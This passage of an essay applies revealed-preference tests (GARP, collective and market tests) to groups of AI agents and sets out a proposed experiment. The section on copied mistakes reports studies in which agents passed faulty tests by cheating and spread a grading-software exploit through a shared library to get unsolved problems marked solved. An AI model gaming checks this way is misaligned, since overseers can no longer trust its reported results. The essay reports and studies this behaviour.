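We can't tell from a rejection whether the members are incoherent or their joint decisions are inefficient. The test can also reject a group only when there are at least three goods and three purchases, so the two purposeful shoppers whose averages contradicted each other would pass. This is the correct result, since both shoppers are coherent.

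In *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009), the same economists tested Russian households that had each reported purchases of 21 goods eight times between 1994 and 2003. All 108 single people satisfied GARP. Of the 148 couples, 31 failed it, but none failed the collective test. To find out how much bargaining power had to shift to explain the failures, the economists divided each purchase between the two members in fixed proportions, let the larger share switch from one member to the other, and checked whether both members could be coherent.

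| Division of the budget | Couples that fail | Simulated random couples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 (same as GARP) | 20.9% | 12.6% |
| 49.5–50.5 | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| 47–53 | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 45–55 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 40–60 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 0–100 | 0% | 0.05% |

Small shifts in power can explain most of the failures. But passing is weak evidence about any one couple, because if one member may make each decision alone, only one random couple in 2,000 fails the test (last column). Real couples also failed GARP more often than random ones, which suggests that their inconsistencies were not just noise.

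*The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* (2007) extends the model to groups of any size. The model is harder to reject for larger groups. A group with at least as many members as recorded choices always passes the test, because we can suppose that a different member made each choice alone. A researcher would need more than 100 choices to have any chance of rejecting the model for a group of 100 AI agents.

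### Markets whose traders keep their purchases private

A researcher studying a market may know prices, incomes and total supply, but not who bought what. Brown and Matzkin (1996) showed in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* that such data can still refute the claim that every trader maximizes a utility function.

Suppose two shoppers together buy everything in a market. In the first week x costs 1 dollar and y costs 2, and the market has 3 units of x and 9 of y. In the second week the prices are swapped, and so are the supplies. The first shopper spends 12 dollars each week and the second spends 9. The first shopper can't have bought more than 3 units of x in the first week, so at least 9 dollars went on y. That bundle would have cost at most 10.50 dollars in the second week. By the same reasoning, the second week's bundle would have cost at most 10.50 dollars in the first.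 Each week the first shopper could have bought the other week's bundle and had money left over, so this shopper's choices contradict each other however the two divided the goods.

The argument depends on knowing each shopper's income. If we knew only that the shoppers had 21 dollars between them, we could suppose that one had all the money in the first week and the other had it all in the second. Each would then have made only one purchase, so neither could have chosen inconsistently.

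Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, stresses that passing the test means some set of coherent traders could have produced the data, not that the market behaves like a representative agent. The two purposeful shoppers also pass this test, although their total purchases fail GARP. Brown also warns that checking observations in pairs isn't enough when there are three or more. A complete test exists, but it can become impractical to compute as the data grow.

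### What researchers have tested on AI

No published study appears to have given a group of interacting language models any of these tests and reported whether the group is coherent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the three-voter cycle to explain how combined ratings of AI agents can form a cycle, but its three raters are hypothetical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory behind budget tests assumes a single agent.

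The closest evidence on votes comes from single models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that one model's answers can behave like the votes of a committee. They had seven open models compare jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Each list had 50 items. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, and then tested strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, this condition requires

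$$P_{AC} \;\ge\; \max(P_{AB},\, P_{BC})$$

Nearly every combination of model and list violated the condition more than chance would explain, and violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that noise around a single ranking can't explain the answers. That conclusion holds if every option is equally noisy, but the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets some options vary more than others, and it can violate the condition too. Suppose y and z have the same average utility, x has a higher average, and z varies much more than the others. Then x might beat y 84 percent of the time but z only 64 percent. A majority cycle like GPT-OSS's is stronger evidence,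 because no Thurstonian model can produce one.

The researchers also fitted a model in which each answer follows one of several rankings, drawn at random. It often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. Fitting the answers to the moral dilemmas took only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, about 2.6 for people and about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings may not represent different value systems, because OLMo 3 7B also needed about 4.9 for city populations, where only one ranking is correct. The method also became less reliable with five rankings in the researchers' simulations. Still, the study shows that we can't assume a single run of a model follows the ranking that fits its pooled answers.

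The nearest thing to a group test for budgets uses a method from *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025). The method repeatedly draws some of each chooser's decisions, sorts the choosers into types whose pooled decisions satisfy GARP, and counts how often any two land in the same type. Among 480 American households compared two at a time, grocery purchases were compatible 99 percent of the time on average. When the method sorted all the households together, an average pair shared a type only 37 percent of the time. Two households may never face budgets that reveal their differences, but a third household's purchases can link theirs into a cycle that violates GARP.

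Seror applied this method to the seven language models that had done best on his moral budget test. On average, a pair shared a type in 30 percent of 500 draws, with individual pairs ranging from 24 to 48 percent. Seror takes this as a sign of a shared moral core, but we can't judge that without knowing how often models that answered at random would share a type. In the household study, he warns that the figure for any one pair depends heavily on the sorting rule. The seven models are now old. Each answered alone, so the study measures how similar they are rather than how they choose together.

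### Shared tastes and copied mistakes

Pooling removes errors only if the members don't share them. *Utility Engineering* found that models with higher exam scores had more similar fitted utilities. The correlation between exam score and the spread of utilities among similarly capable models was −0.98. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because companies train them on overlapping text. If so, a committee of models from several companies may be less diverse than it looks.

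These models date from 2024 or earlier. Similar utilities don't prove that the models share errors, since two models may agree by both judging an outcome correctly. The weaker models' choices also fit their utilities poorly, so some of the apparent convergence may only reflect less noise in the stronger models' choices.

Agents can also pick up mistakes from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared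 with 2 percent of the others.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent copying. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying far more than GPT-5.5, so the setting may matter.

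Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A hundred agents had solved 37 of 71 math problems when one agent found a flaw in the grading software. A way to exploit it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Both cases concern how agents act rather than what they prefer. An agent that wants its work to pass may have learned a new way to get it passed without changing how it ranks outcomes. The cases still matter for pooled choices, because if agents can see one another's answers, a larger group may only spread a mistake further. A researcher who wants independent votes should therefore collect them before the agents see what the others chose.

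### Coherence and efficiency together

Since coherence and efficiency are separate properties, a group can have either, both or neither.

| | Efficient outcome | Inefficient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent members | Traders with fixed reservation prices trade in Smith's market at $2.00, and everyone who can gain does | Two bargaining agents each refuse less than 60 percent of the gains, so they never reach a deal |
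| Incoherent members | Traders' valuations drift by up to 20 cents, but never far enough to change who trades at $2.00 | Random shoppers buy bundles worth 12 on average to people who could have had 18 |

The stubborn bargainers illustrate a danger that Hadfield and Koh describe. An owner can benefit from making an agent less eager to settle, but if every owner does this, the agents may destroy the gains they were supposed to divide. The random shoppers' purchases are coherent only on average, which shows why researchers need to test the group separately from its members.

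### One experiment for all three properties

A single experiment could measure the coherence of the members and of the group, as well as the efficiency of the outcome. Suppose each of 12 agents shops for a client, and the prompt states how that client values two goods. As in the market experiments, the agents would act on assigned preferences instead of their own.

Each agent would first shop alone, dividing 25 budgets among goods at varying prices. Its choices would give it a CCEI and show how well it serves its client. The agents would then start with different holdings and spend another 25 rounds trading with a dealer at posted prices and with one another on any terms they like. The researcher would apply GARP to the group's total holdings after each round and use the households test to check whether shifts in bargaining power could explain any failures. To look for cycles and gaps, the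 dealer could also offer swaps between rounds that go through only if no agent objects.

The researcher could measure efficiency as the smallest share of the group's goods that, divided in the best way, would leave every client as well off as they are now. Suppose two clients each value x units of one good and y units of another at xy, and they end up with (9, 1) and (1, 9). Each bundle is worth 9, but so is (3, 3). Giving both clients (3, 3) would take six units of each good instead of ten, so efficiency is 60 percent.

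Random agents would face the same prices and rules, refusing only trades that leave their clients worse off. Their efficiency would show how much the rules achieve by themselves, as with the zero-intelligence traders. Random agents would also do well on a test of group coherence because their errors largely cancel out, so we would learn little if a group of language models passed too. If the models failed where the random agents passed, they probably share a bias that changes with prices.

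The researcher should also vary the order of prices. For some groups the price of one good would rise from 1 dollar to 4 and fall back to 1, while for others it would stay at 1 throughout. If the groups then hold different proportions of the two goods, their choices depend on the path prices took. The researcher would repeat this with everyone's holdings reset before the last round. If the difference disappears, it came from changes in who owns what, as with the gold and silver traders. If it remains, the agents are probably reacting to the earlier prices themselves.

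To study copying, the researcher could let agents in half of the groups see each other's purchases, and plant agents that spend everything on whichever good is more expensive. If the other members spend half their budgets on each good on average, the group's total purchases start to contradict each other once more than a third of the agents (at least five in a group of 12) follow the planted agents' rule.

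Each agent would then shop alone again. If an agent went back to serving its client as before, it had copied the others only while it was among them. If it kept buying the expensive good, the group would have changed how it chooses by itself. Economists ask a similar question about people who move in together, and *It's complicated* (2026) develops a test of whether preferences are the same for singles and couples.
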